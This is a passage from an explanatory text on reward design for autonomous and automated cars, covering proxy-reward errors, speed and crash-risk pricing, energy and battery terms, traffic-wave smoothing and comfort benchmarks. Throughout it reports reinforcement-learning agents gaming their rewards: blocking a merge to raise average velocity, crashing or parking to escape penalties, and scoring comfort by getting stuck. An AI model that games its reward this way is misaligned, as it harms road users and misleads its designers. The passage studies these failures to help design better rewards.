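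They also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. These detectors did poorly on the velocity task. Two of the three rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The third did so 71% of the time.

### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort errors in a reward function into three kinds, and their traffic experiments include at least one of each.

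A reward with wrong weights counts the right things in the wrong proportions. One tested reward penalised acceleration too little, and another penalised lane changes too little. Acceleration stood for carbon emissions in this example, so the first reward penalised emissions too little.

A reward uses the wrong concept when it represents the same idea with a different quantity from the one intended. Congestion, for example, can mean long commutes or low velocity, and the merging experiment shows how much these two measures can diverge.

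A reward has the wrong scope when it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. One example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In the simulator, the reward counted velocity only near the merge.

| Training reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | wrong weight | no |
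| Penalises lane changes too little | wrong weight | yes, suddenly |
| Average velocity instead of commute time | wrong concept | yes, suddenly |
| Velocity near the merge only | wrong scope | yes, suddenly |

Only the weak penalty on acceleration did no harm, and even that result is less clear than it looks in the table. For the detection test, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. In the merging task with a wrong weight, presumably the acceleration case, 7 of the 10 labelled policies were problematic. In the velocity case, 7 of 23 were. The labels are relative to other policies on the same task, so a "problematic" policy may be only somewhat worse than the others. Still, this one case is not enough to conclude that wrong weights are harmless, especially as the other wrong weight did harm.

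The rewards at the start of this section can be sorted the same way. Rewarding speed when the passenger wants to arrive soon uses the wrong concept. A reward that penalizes only the passenger's own travel time has the wrong scope, because it leaves out the other people on the road.

### Later versions of the merging experiment

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated the velocity experiment and got the same behaviour, with automated cars blocking the slip road. Their figures are median true rewards over five training runs, where closer to zero is better:

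| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2,280 |
| Trained on average velocity | −57,380 |
| Trained on average velocity, with a penalty for unusual situations | −1,150 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

Training on average velocity produced a result 25 times worse than simply driving like a person.

They also explain why velocity looks like a good measure beforehand. In ordinary human driving, higher average velocity goes with shorter commutes. People hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so data about human driving contain almost no cases in which average velocity is high but commutes are long. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite correlation in the same task, but they measured it on their own agents' driving. The two findings are compatible because the correlation depends on who is driving.

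Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy builds on this. They penalise the agent for getting into situations that human-like driving rarely produces:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, \tilde R) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the training reward. Under human-like driving, σ is how much that reward varies and r is its correlation with the true reward. The χ² term measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions, $\mu_\pi$, departs from the human-like mix, $\mu_0$. If r is 1, the penalty vanishes and the agent can optimise freely. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent has to stay to ordinary driving.

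The remedy halved the loss compared with human-like driving, even though the agent never received the true reward. But the −1,150 is the result for the best of several penalty strengths, and the researchers needed the true reward to know which was best. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who has only the proxy cannot choose that way. Their alternative still requires the designer to assume a correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but it trains the agent against the worst reward function that has that correlation. In the traffic task and others, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive true rewards.

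These studies agree closely, but they all use the same merging task, so they amount to one well-tested example. It applies only to developers whose reward includes other vehicles' speeds, which is why the agent gained by stopping its own cars. A robotaxi rewarded only for its own speed would have no reason to stop on a slip road, though it might force its way into traffic.

### Pricing three minutes

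A designer who has decided to penalize travel time must then choose the size of the penalty. The 10 km trip across town takes 12 minutes at a steady 50 km/h and 15 minutes at 40 km/h. The designer must decide whether saving three minutes is worth the extra risk.

The US Department of Transportation recommends valuing an hour of local personal travel at half the median household's hourly income, or about $20. At $20 an hour, three minutes are worth $1.00.

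For risk, the standard tool is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. It relates the number of crashes A on a road to the average speed of its traffic:

$$\frac{A_1}{A_0} = \left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^n$$

Nilsson set the exponent n at 2 for crashes with any injury, 3 for crashes with a serious injury or death, and 4 for fatal crashes. If average speed falls from 50 to 40 km/h, the ratio of new to old speed is 0.8, and the model predicts 36% fewer injury crashes and 59% fewer fatal ones. In a 2009 revision, *The Power Model of the Relationship Between Speed and Road Safety*, Rune Elvik found smaller exponents in towns than on rural roads. His urban estimates are about 3 for deaths, 1.5 for crashes with serious injuries and 1 for crashes with slight injuries, though the figure for deaths is very uncertain. Elvik later found that an exponential curve fits the data at least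 as well as the power model. On that curve, each 1 km/h reduction in speed cuts crashes by the same percentage, whatever the starting speed.

The baseline at 50 km/h is the death rate for human drivers given earlier, one per 148 million km. At a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, the risk of death on a 10 km trip costs $0.96. If that risk is proportional to the cube of speed, slowing to 40 km/h reduces it by 49%, which saves $0.47.

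The slower trip saves more by reducing injuries than by reducing deaths. The Department values a serious injury at 10.5% of a life and a minor one at 0.3%. If each crash injures one person, the rates from Waymo's human benchmark and Elvik's urban exponents imply that the slower trip saves another $0.58 in serious injuries and $0.20 in minor ones.

| Assumptions | Value of three minutes | Crash harm avoided | Better speed |
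|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, exponent 3 | $1.00 | $0.47 | 50 km/h |
| Deaths only, exponent 4 | $1.00 | $0.57 | 50 km/h |
| Deaths and injuries | $1.00 | $1.24 | 40 km/h |
| Deaths and injuries, two passengers | $2.00 | $1.24 | 50 km/h |
| Deaths and injuries, a car with 80% less crash harm | $1.00 | $0.25 | 50 km/h |

Counting injuries makes the slower speed the better choice for one passenger, but adding a second passenger makes the faster speed better again. Including injuries in the reward function matters more here than the choice of exponent, which researchers have argued about for decades. For one passenger and a human-level crash rate, the two speeds tie when time is valued at about $25 an hour, uncomfortably close to the $20 used in the calculation. An empty robotaxi saves no passenger any time, so it should probably drive more slowly than one carrying passengers, unless it is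 holding up traffic or someone is waiting for it.

The last row of the table leads somewhere strange. Counting deaths only, with an exponent of 3, the cost of each kilometre is

$$\frac{w}{v} + h\left(\frac{v}{50}\right)^3$$

where w is $20 an hour and h is the cost of the risk of death per kilometre at 50 km/h, about $0.096. This is lowest at

$$v = \left(\frac{50^3\,w}{3h}\right)^{1/4} \approx 54 \text{ km/h}$$

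For a car with a tenth of the risk, the same formula gives more than 95 km/h. Without a speed limit, a car that minimised this cost would therefore drive through town at motorway speed. But its lower risk was measured at ordinary speeds, and the data don't show that the risk would stay as low at 95 km/h.

A more basic problem is that the power model describes the effect of changing the average speed of all the traffic on a road, for instance with a new speed limit. When only one car slows to 40 km/h and the others do 50, it still has more time to stop for a pedestrian, but the cars behind catch up with it and some overtake.

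Research on individual cars gives a different curve. Kloeden and colleagues' 1997 study, *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, compared the speeds of cars that had crashed in Adelaide with those of other cars passing the same places. On roads with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit. Near 60 km/h, this means risk rises with almost the ninth power of speed. Some of the difference may come from the drivers, since people who choose to speed may also have other risky habits that a robotaxi lacks.

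For one car, basic mechanics may be a better guide than either curve. Suppose a child steps into the road 13.3 m ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². A car travelling at 40 km/h stops just in time, but one travelling at 50 km/h hits the child at about 34 km/h.

That danger is concentrated on streets where somebody might step into the road, so the car doesn't need one speed for the whole trip. If 2 km of the route run past schools and parked cars, slowing to 40 km/h only there adds 36 seconds to the trip, worth $0.20 at the same value of time.

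## Energy, battery wear and computing power

An electric car can waste electricity by driving too slowly as well as too fast. On a level road at a steady speed, its energy goes to three things. The tyres lose some as they flex, which engineers call rolling resistance, and this loss per kilometre is nearly the same at any speed. Air drag takes more energy per kilometre the faster the car goes, in proportion to the square of the speed. The computers, sensors and heating or air conditioning draw a roughly constant power for as long as the trip lasts, so they use most per kilometre when the car is slow. The energy per unit of distance is

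$$\frac{E}{d} = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(C_r m g + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, C_dA\, v^2\right) + \frac{P}{v}$$

Here η is the efficiency of the motor and drivetrain, $C_r$ is the rolling-resistance coefficient, m is the car's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air, $C_dA$ is the drag area (frontal area times drag coefficient), v is the speed and P is the constant load.

Rolling resistance does not depend on v, so it has no effect on the cheapest speed. That speed is where the rise in drag exactly cancels the fall in the constant load's share:

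$$\frac{\rho\, C_dA\, v}{\eta} = \frac{P}{v^2} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; v^* = \left(\frac{\eta P}{\rho\, C_dA}\right)^{1/3}$$

With a drag area of 0.7 m², an air density of 1.2 kg/m³ and 90% efficiency, a car uses the least energy per kilometre at about 46 km/h when the load is 2 kW and 29 km/h when it is 0.5 kW. On a cold day, with the heater raising the load to 5 kW, that speed would be 63 km/h. The table gives the energy use of a car of about two tonnes in watt-hours per kilometre.

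| Speed | Rolling resistance | Air drag | 2 kW load | Total at 2 kW | Total at 0.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 60 | 1 | 200 | 261 | 111 |
| 30 km/h | 60 | 9 | 67 | 136 | 86 |
| 50 km/h | 60 | 25 | 40 | 125 | 95 |
| 100 km/h | 60 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 165 |

These amounts of energy cost little. Suppose electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the 10 km trip across town, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h saves about 1 cent at the lower load and nothing at the higher one, but adds three minutes, worth $1.00. On a 100 km motorway trip, driving at 120 km/h instead of 100 adds about 70 cents of electricity and saves ten minutes, worth $3.33. A realistic energy term should therefore have little effect on cruising speed. It matters more for choices that don't lengthen the trip, such as how the car brakes.

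### Charging for energy by the second or by the kilometre

A reward function that deducts the energy used at each step penalises power (energy per second), which always rises with speed and so is lowest when the car stands still. If nothing else in the reward favours arriving, the agent stays parked. With a 2 kW load, a parked car uses 0.5 kWh in 15 minutes, while a car that drives 10 km at 46 km/h uses about 1.25 kWh.

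A penalty on energy per kilometre removes this incentive. A parked car uses energy and covers no distance, so its energy per kilometre is infinite. The steady speed that minimises energy per kilometre is the 46 km/h from the formula. Penalising the energy used each second gives the same answer if the car has to complete a fixed route, because the penalties then add up to the energy for the whole trip.

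Energy per kilometre can still be a misleading measure when the agent chooses the route. Driving 10 km through slow streets at 20 km/h takes 164 Wh per kilometre, or 1.64 kWh in total. A 15 km ring road at 46 km/h takes 125 Wh per kilometre, but 1.87 kWh in total. An agent that minimises energy per kilometre would choose the ring road and use more electricity. Penalising the total energy used over a completed trip is safer.

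### Penalising the braking that recovers energy

The formula above covers steady driving, but cars in cities stop often. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 54 Wh of kinetic energy, and reaching that speed takes about 60 Wh from the battery. An electric car can recover part of this through regenerative braking, in which the motor works as a generator. If it recovers 65% of the kinetic energy, the battery gets back 35 Wh and the car loses 25 Wh, enough to drive 200 m. With friction brakes alone, it loses all 60 Wh.

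Many reward functions penalise the size of the acceleration, whether the car is speeding up or slowing down, and treat this as a penalty on energy use. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, point out the error. Such a penalty discourages the very braking that puts energy back into the battery. They replace it with a term based on signed power:

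$$e = \frac{\max(P_w, 0) - \eta_r \max(-P_w, 0)}{P_{\text{scale}}}$$

$P_w$ is the power at the wheels, which is negative when the car brakes hard enough for the motor to generate electricity. The recovery efficiency $\eta_r$ is 0.65, and $P_{\text{scale}}$ only sets the units. The reward function subtracts e, so recovered energy raises the score.

The 1,500 kg car travelling at 8 m/s needs about 25 kW at the wheels to speed up at 2 m/s², and returns about 15 kW to the battery when it slows down at the same rate. The unsigned penalty is the same in both cases, while the signed term counts speeding up as a loss of 25 and slowing down as a gain of 15. With the signed term, an agent can't gain from speeding up just to brake again, because braking never recovers all the energy used to speed up. It could gain this way if the reward counted only recovered energy.

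Sabaa and Emam tested the two terms on a simulated electric car that had to follow a curved path and stop at the end. They gave some agents information about only the car's present situation and gave others a preview of the bends and target speeds up to 30 m ahead. They compared the agents with a predictive controller that plans the next five seconds at every step.

| Controller | Share of driving energy recovered |
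|---|---|
| Learned, unsigned penalty | 9.3% |
| Learned, unsigned penalty, with preview | 23.1% |
| Learned, signed power | 32.7% |
| Learned, signed power, with preview | 47.9% |
| Predictive controller | 59.9% |

The agent with both improvements also followed the path more closely than the first agent, with a typical sideways error of 0.31 m instead of 0.46 m, so recovering energy did not require less accurate steering.

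This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the signed term. The reward already penalised acceleration separately with a weight of 0.15, and the unsigned "energy" term penalised it again with a weight of 0.30. Switching to signed power cut the total penalty on acceleration to a third, which may explain some of the improvement. In another test, the vehicle used 27 kJ after the full training schedule and 64 kJ after training on the curved path alone. But the energy term had no weight in the curved-path training, so this result is better evidence for including the term than for introducing it late.

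The share of energy recovered is also a poor target, because the battery's owner pays for net energy use. In the same study, two conventional controllers each recovered about 25 kJ, as much as the predictive controller. Their net use was still 33 kJ and 32 kJ, compared with 17 kJ for the predictive controller, because they had wasted more energy speeding up.

These results all come from simulations at speeds up to 29 km/h. The main test path was only 52 m long, so the final stop accounted for much of the energy. A car on a long open road would recover a far smaller share.

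Smoothness is not a reliable guide to energy use. In simulations for *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025), an automated controller reduced speed fluctuations in a ten-car group by up to 47%, but the largest fuel saving was under 3%.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In heavy traffic, one car's braking can spread backwards as a stop-and-go wave. Each driver brakes a little harder than the driver in front, until somebody stops for no visible reason. A car with a larger gap ahead can absorb the wave by slowing early and gently, so the queue is moving again by the time the car reaches it.

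A research consortium called CIRCLES tested this on real traffic in November 2022, with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A project overview from the U.S. Department of Energy gives the goal as energy savings of at least 10%. People steered the cars, and software controlled the speed. According to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, 97 of the cars ran a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was

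$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2 (v - v_{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4 \times [\text{gap outside its limits}]$$

Here $a$ is the car's acceleration and $v_{\text{target}}$ is a speed that a central server recommends from live traffic data. The sum averages the fuel use of the controlled car and the human-driven cars behind it. The last term applies when the car in front is too close or too far away.

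The team needed five versions to get there. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe how each one behaved in simulation:

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deducts the car's own fuel use and its acceleration | Cars crashed to escape the deductions and left very large gaps |
| 2 | Adds 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside the limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most controllers worsened fuel economy |
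| 3 | Counts the fuel of the 24 cars behind as well | No crashes or stopping, and 20% more miles per gallon for the group, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Adds a small penalty that grows with the gap | Reasonable gaps and 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 (used on the road) | Replaces the growing gap penalty with one for missing the target speed | Reasonable gaps and 23% more miles per gallon |

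The first version failed in the way a pure time penalty can. The limits on the gap address another problem, that the car can minimize its energy use by stopping. Jang and colleagues call this "the degenerate energy-optimal solution."

In versions 1 to 4, the agent chose the acceleration directly. Version 2 added gap limits, which the final design of this controller enforced by overriding the agent. The car had to speed up when the gap exceeded 120 m or the distance driven in six seconds, whichever was longer, and brake when the time to collision fell below six seconds. Time to collision can miss tailgating, so the calculation exaggerated the controlled car's speed by about 13% plus 1 m/s. At 30 m/s, this forces a gap of at least 30 m.

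The agent had less control on the road, where it could only change the settings of the factory cruise control. The cruise control handled the braking itself and offered following gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The software kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average.

In simulations where 4% of cars were controlled, fuel savings depended heavily on the traffic. The controller used on the road cut fuel per mile by about 3% at a bottleneck, by 17% to 23% in traffic with a strong wave, and not at all in free-flowing traffic. An alternative controller saved 25% to 29% in free-flowing traffic, but only by driving 28% to 34% slower. A designer who considered only fuel economy would have chosen the alternative, but the team did not use it above 60 mph because it was so slow.

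The road results are much less certain. Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road tracked every vehicle, and the researchers estimated each one's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration. On the three mornings they analysed, vehicles close behind a controlled car used less fuel on average than those further back, and their speeds varied less. On the Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 within 300 m of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 m.

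Jang and colleagues are careful about this, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and traffic differs too much from day to day to compare mornings. The server that set target speeds also responded slowly or not at all on the Thursday. The fuel figures measure fuel per second, and vehicles close behind the controlled cars were also slower. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second even when it burns more per mile, so the result does not show that any journey used less fuel.

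Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, estimated how much fuel smoother driving could have saved on the same road. They took more than 500,000 vehicle paths reconstructed from nine weeks of camera data. For each one, they calculated a smoother drive with the same start, finish and travel time, which never fell more than 0.1 mile (160 m) behind the original. Petrol cars would have used 9.8% to 14.1% less fuel, depending on the lane. With an extra gap of only 32 m, they would still have saved 6% to 11%. Trucks would have saved 26% to 32%. On a morning when a crash or similar incident had closed several lanes, the average saving for cars in the fast lane was only 2.5%.

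These are limits for a car that knows in advance how traffic will move and is never cut off. Ji and colleagues also list a field saving of 12% to 16% for reinforcement-learning controllers, which seems to refer to the CIRCLES test. That looks too high for a test in which controlled cars produced about 1% of the recorded data, although the two projects use different fuel models. Jang and colleagues report no percentage saving on the road.

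### Whose energy counts

Some early CIRCLES controllers reduced their own car's fuel use without reducing the total for the traffic around it. Version 3, whose reward also counted the energy used by the cars behind, reduced both. That version also planned further ahead and remembered the leading car's speed, so the wider energy term may not explain all of the improvement.

Including other cars' energy use in the reward can change what the controlled car does. Suppose that absorbing a traffic wave raises the controlled car's energy use by 10% and lowers that of each of the 24 cars behind it by 1%. The group saves 14% of one car's consumption. The controlled car would make the manoeuvre if its reward counted the group's energy use, but not if it counted only the car's own.

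Including other vehicles' energy use in the reward has its own risks. An agent may improve a traffic average by holding some cars back, as in the merging experiment. The CIRCLES reward also left out cars in the next lane, whose drivers may brake or change lanes because of the gap in front of the automated car. An operator that pays only for its own electricity gains nothing from fuel that other drivers save, so it has little reason to include their energy use voluntarily.

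### Slowing down before a red light

At traffic lights, what benefits the passenger of an autonomous car often benefits other road users too. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 300 m from a light that will turn green in 30 seconds. If it keeps its speed, it arrives after 22 seconds and has to stop. If it immediately slows to 36 km/h, it reaches the line just as the light changes and can keep moving. The passenger loses no time, and the car loses only about half as much kinetic energy as it would by stopping. The cars behind have to slow down too, so they also save energy, even if their drivers don't know when the light will change.

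In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, Jayawardana, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to control cars in about a million simulated traffic scenarios, covering 6,011 junctions with traffic lights in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. If every car used eco-driving, carbon emissions at the junctions would fall by 11% to 22%, with no loss of traffic flow.

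With only 10% of cars taking part, the cities would get between a quarter and a half of the full benefit, because ordinary drivers end up following the smoother cars. About 20% of the junctions accounted for nearly 70% of the savings. This set of junctions varied a lot with the share of cars taking part, so a city would have to update its choice as that share changed.

This is stronger evidence than a test on one junction, but it still comes from a simulation. Some real drivers will overtake a car that slows down 300 m before a light, and the study's safety proxies, such as time to collision, do not measure reactions like this. The percentages also apply only to emissions near junctions, so the saving over a whole trip would be smaller. An electric car has less to gain than a petrol car because it recovers part of its braking energy.

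### Computers on board

The constant load includes the computer that drives the car. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) considers a billion self-driving cars, each driving for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer. The computers would use about 307 TWh a year, and the paper estimates that their emissions would be about the same as those of all the world's data centres at the time. In over 90% of the paper's scenarios, each computer would have to use less than 1.2 kW to keep the fleet's computing emissions below that level.

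Newer figures vary widely. Elon Musk said in June 2024 that Tesla's next driving computer might draw up to 800 watts in complicated surroundings. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Thor, a robotics module released in 2025, at 40 to 130 watts. A robotaxi may also carry a backup computer, cooling and sensors that draw a lot of power. Efficient chips do not guarantee a small load, because developers tend to use the spare capacity for larger models.

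The load matters most in slow traffic. At an average of 25 km/h, 840 watts adds 34 Wh to every kilometre, while 130 watts adds 5. *Trade-offs between automation and light vehicle electrification* (Mohan, Sripad and colleagues, 2020) estimates that automation would reduce an electric car's range by 10% to 15% in the city and 5% to 10% in the suburbs. The estimate includes drag from roof sensors.

Most driving agents cannot change this load, so its cost depends only on how long the trip takes. At 840 watts, it adds about 14 cents an hour, compared with $20 for the passenger's time. An agent that could switch off sensors or process fewer camera images would be more worrying. Halving the computing power would save about 0.3 cents per kilometre at 25 km/h. At human drivers' fatality rate, the risk of death costs nearly 10 cents per kilometre, so a 3% increase in that risk would cancel the saving.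 An increase that small would be very hard to detect by testing. It is therefore sensible to choose efficient hardware before training and keep computing power out of the agent's control.

### Battery ageing

A battery loses capacity as it ages, and the operator's charging habits affect how quickly. Fast charging can push lithium into the negative electrode faster than the electrode can absorb it, especially in the cold. Some of the lithium then settles on the surface as metal and stops storing energy. Unwanted chemical reactions also age the battery while the car is parked, and they usually run faster when the battery is hot or nearly full.

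Studies of real cars have reached different conclusions about how much fast charging affects batteries. Geotab, a fleet-tracking company, reported in 2026 on about 22,700 electric vehicles. Those that often used chargers above 100 kW lost about 3% of their capacity a year, compared with about 1.5% for those that rarely used fast chargers. Recurrent, a battery-monitoring company, had earlier compared more than 12,000 Teslas and found no significant difference in range between frequent and infrequent fast charging. Neither study assigned cars to chargers at random, and cars that often use fast chargers may also be driven further or kept in hotter places. The two studies also differed in their cars, battery types and charging speeds.

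Even the larger effect is affordable for a busy robotaxi. Suppose a new battery costs $9,000 and the operator replaces it after it has lost 30% of its capacity. Each percentage point lost then costs $300, so losing an extra 1.5 points a year costs $450, or $1.23 a day. If fast charging lets the car carry one more passenger a day, the extra fare probably covers that cost.

A reward function for single trips would miss battery wear, because the damage appears over years. The designer has to estimate the wear from each charge and deduct it at the time. The agent can avoid a simpler penalty on high charge by keeping the battery nearly empty, but this could leave the car stranded. Several Waymo cars ran out of battery in the gridlock of July 2026, and a stranded car costs far more than a slightly older battery. One reasonable design would penalise long periods above about 80% charge and require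 a minimum reserve.

Laboratory evidence does not support adding a penalty that counts every burst of acceleration as battery wear. In *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* (2024), Geslin, Xu and colleagues tested 92 commercial battery cells for about two years. Cells that discharged in an irregular pattern, as they do in real driving, lasted up to 38% longer than cells that discharged at a constant rate with the same average current. The experiment did not compare driving styles, so it does not show that a car should drive jerkily to save its battery.

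### Empty cars that avoid parking fees

A car without a passenger has no passenger's time to save, so energy costs and parking fees may determine what it does next. With a 0.5 kW load, circling the block at 30 km/h uses about 2.6 kWh of electricity an hour, which costs 44 cents, while driving at 5 km/h uses 0.8 kWh, which costs 14 cents. If parking costs $4 an hour, an agent whose reward function counts only electricity and parking costs will keep driving as slowly as it can.

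In *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem*, Millard-Ball (2019) put the cost of cruising instead of parking at about 50 cents an hour, including wear and maintenance. Cruising costs less at low speeds, so empty cars have an incentive to create congestion together, even without communicating. In his traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco, 2,000 such cars slowed traffic to under 2 mph. He estimated that self-driving cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres, partly because avoiding parking fees would make driving there cheaper.

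His model concerns privately owned cars whose owners want to avoid paying for parking. A robotaxi can often pick up another passenger instead, though it has the same incentive when demand is low. Raising the energy charge would help only a little, because the cheapest way to cruise uses so little energy. A charge per kilometre would also help only a little, because a car crawling at 5 km/h covers only 5 km in an hour.

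Millard-Ball proposes two charges, one for the time a car occupies the public road, whether moving or parked, and one for distance or energy. Cruising would then cost as much in road-space charges as parking at the kerb, plus the electricity, so parking would be cheaper.

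## Passenger comfort

An empty car can brake and corner as sharply as its tyres allow, but the same driving can give a passenger nausea or a strained neck. The car's sensors record every push the passenger feels, but not whether the passenger is frightened, so they measure only part of comfort. A comfort rule that suits an ordinary trip can also keep the car from braking hard when someone steps into the road.

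### Acceleration, jerk and the nuPlan limits

Acceleration along the car presses passengers into the seat or against the belt. Acceleration across the car pushes them sideways in a bend. This sideways acceleration equals v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the bend's radius. With a 50 m radius, it is 2.5 m/s² at 40 km/h and 3.9 m/s² at 50 km/h. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also affects comfort because people can brace against a steady push more easily than a sudden one.

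The designers of the nuPlan benchmark fitted their comfort limits to recorded human driving. *SimLingo* (2025), a paper on a driving model that faced the same limits in another benchmark, lists them:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk along the car | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Jerk in all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
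| Rate of turning | 0.95 radians/s |
| Change in the rate of turning | 1.93 radians/s² |

A drive that breaks any one limit gets zero for comfort, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the benchmark.

Some of these limits are loose. A car could take the 50 m bend at 56 km/h without exceeding the limit on sideways acceleration. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* gives 3 m/s² as a typical threshold, which would limit the car to 44 km/h. The right limit also depends on local traffic. *Shift & Drift* (2026) raised the limit on longitudinal jerk to 6.0 m/s³ for dense European streets, because the default would have penalised reasonable driving there.

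### One stop from 50 km/h

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres to stop. The last column shows the stopping distance if the braking has to build up gradually, within nuPlan's jerk limit of 4.13 m/s³.

| Braking rate | Time | Distance | Distance with the jerk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (gentle) | 6.9 s | 48 m | 52 m |
| 8 m/s² (emergency) | 1.7 s | 12 m | 24 m |

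The jerk limit hardly affects the gentle stop but doubles the emergency stopping distance. With the limit, braking takes almost two seconds to build up to 8 m/s², and without it the car would already have stopped by then.

If a pedestrian is 20 m ahead when braking begins, a car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² stops 8 m short. A car with the jerk limit hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h, and one that brakes gently does so at 38 km/h.

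### Motion sickness

A ride can stay well within all of these limits and still make people sick. ISO 2631-1, the international standard on how vibration affects people, assesses sickness separately from roughness. Sickness comes mainly from slow, repeated motion below about 0.5 cycles per second, and people are most sensitive to roughly one cycle every five seconds. The standard adds up the exposure over a trip of length T as a dose:

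$$\text{dose} = \sqrt{\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt}$$

Here $a_w$ is the acceleration, filtered to give most weight to the frequencies that cause sickness. The percentage of adults who would vomit is roughly a third of the dose.

Suppose a car's speed drifts 2 km/h above and below its average in a five-second cycle. Its acceleration peaks at 0.7 m/s² and its jerk at 0.9 m/s³, both well within nuPlan's limits. After half an hour the motion sickness dose is about 21, so the formula predicts that 7% of passengers would vomit. The formula applies to vertical motion, such as a ship's, so 7% is only a rough guide for a car. A reward function could still deduct a small multiple of $a_w^2$ at each step, which would penalise long spells of mild swaying as well as single jolts.

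### How comfort scores go wrong

Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator, uses nuPlan's comfort limits. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight driving models on the benchmark and found that the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and reports the share that stay within the limits. A car that drives for 100 seconds and breaks a limit in 40 of them scores 60%. If it then gets stuck for another 100 seconds, its score rises to 80%. The two models with the lowest driving scores had the highest comfort scores, because they got stuck so often.

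Coding errors made this worse. The software assumed 10 measurements a second when there were 20, which doubled the calculated jerk, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians. Cars therefore failed in almost every segment in which they moved. Correcting the code lowered the correlation only to 0.66. The correlation fell to 0.06 when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored each hundredth of the route instead of each second. With this scoring, faster-driving models tended to be less comfortable, as expected, but eight models are too few to estimate the strength of that link.

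A pass-or-fail check also gives an agent no reason to drive more gently than the limit requires. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that planners failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of evaluations on the NAVSIM benchmark. They also found that the Plan-R1 planner's average peak longitudinal jerk rose by 0.14 m/s³ in one traffic setting and 0.21 m/s³ in another after reinforcement learning, while its comfort score fell by less than one percentage point in both. Few passengers would notice such a small increase, but an agent trained for longer could get much closer to the limit without losing any reward.

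### Fear, ratings and repeat bookings

Motion sensors don't measure the fear that safe but late braking can cause. Suppose two cars approach a stationary queue at 50 km/h. One brakes at 2 m/s², starting 48 m away, and the other at 4 m/s², starting 24 m away. Both stay within nuPlan's braking limit, but the passenger in the second car is still travelling at full speed less than two seconds from the queue. Driving at a steady speed very close to a lorry can also be frightening, even though it produces no acceleration.

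Developers could also ask passengers to rate their trips, but those who reply may not be typical. If 10% of passengers are unhappy, and unhappy passengers are three times as likely to leave a rating, they account for 25% of the ratings. A rating may also reflect the fare or a dirty seat. And when a whole trip gets a single rating, it is hard for the agent to tell which of several thousand control decisions caused a complaint.

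Repeat bookings are harder to dismiss as evidence of comfort than passengers' stated opinions. But it may take weeks to learn that someone has stopped using the service, and they may have left because of a new job or a cheaper competitor. Ratings and bookings are better suited to checking a comfort measure across thousands of trips than to training an agent directly.

### How people want to be driven

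In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. Participants drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated automated cars with different styles, including their own. They tended to choose the style they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively.

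A car that copied its passenger's driving would therefore often be too aggressive, and asking passengers whether they want a car that drives like them would not reveal the mistake. Preferences also varied with the driving situation, so a single "defensiveness" setting may not suit a whole trip, even if passengers choose it themselves.

A 2019 test-track study by Ekman and colleagues similarly found that people trusted a car with a defensive driving style more than one with an aggressive style. However, participants in such studies don't have to arrive anywhere on time, and they might be less patient on a real journey.

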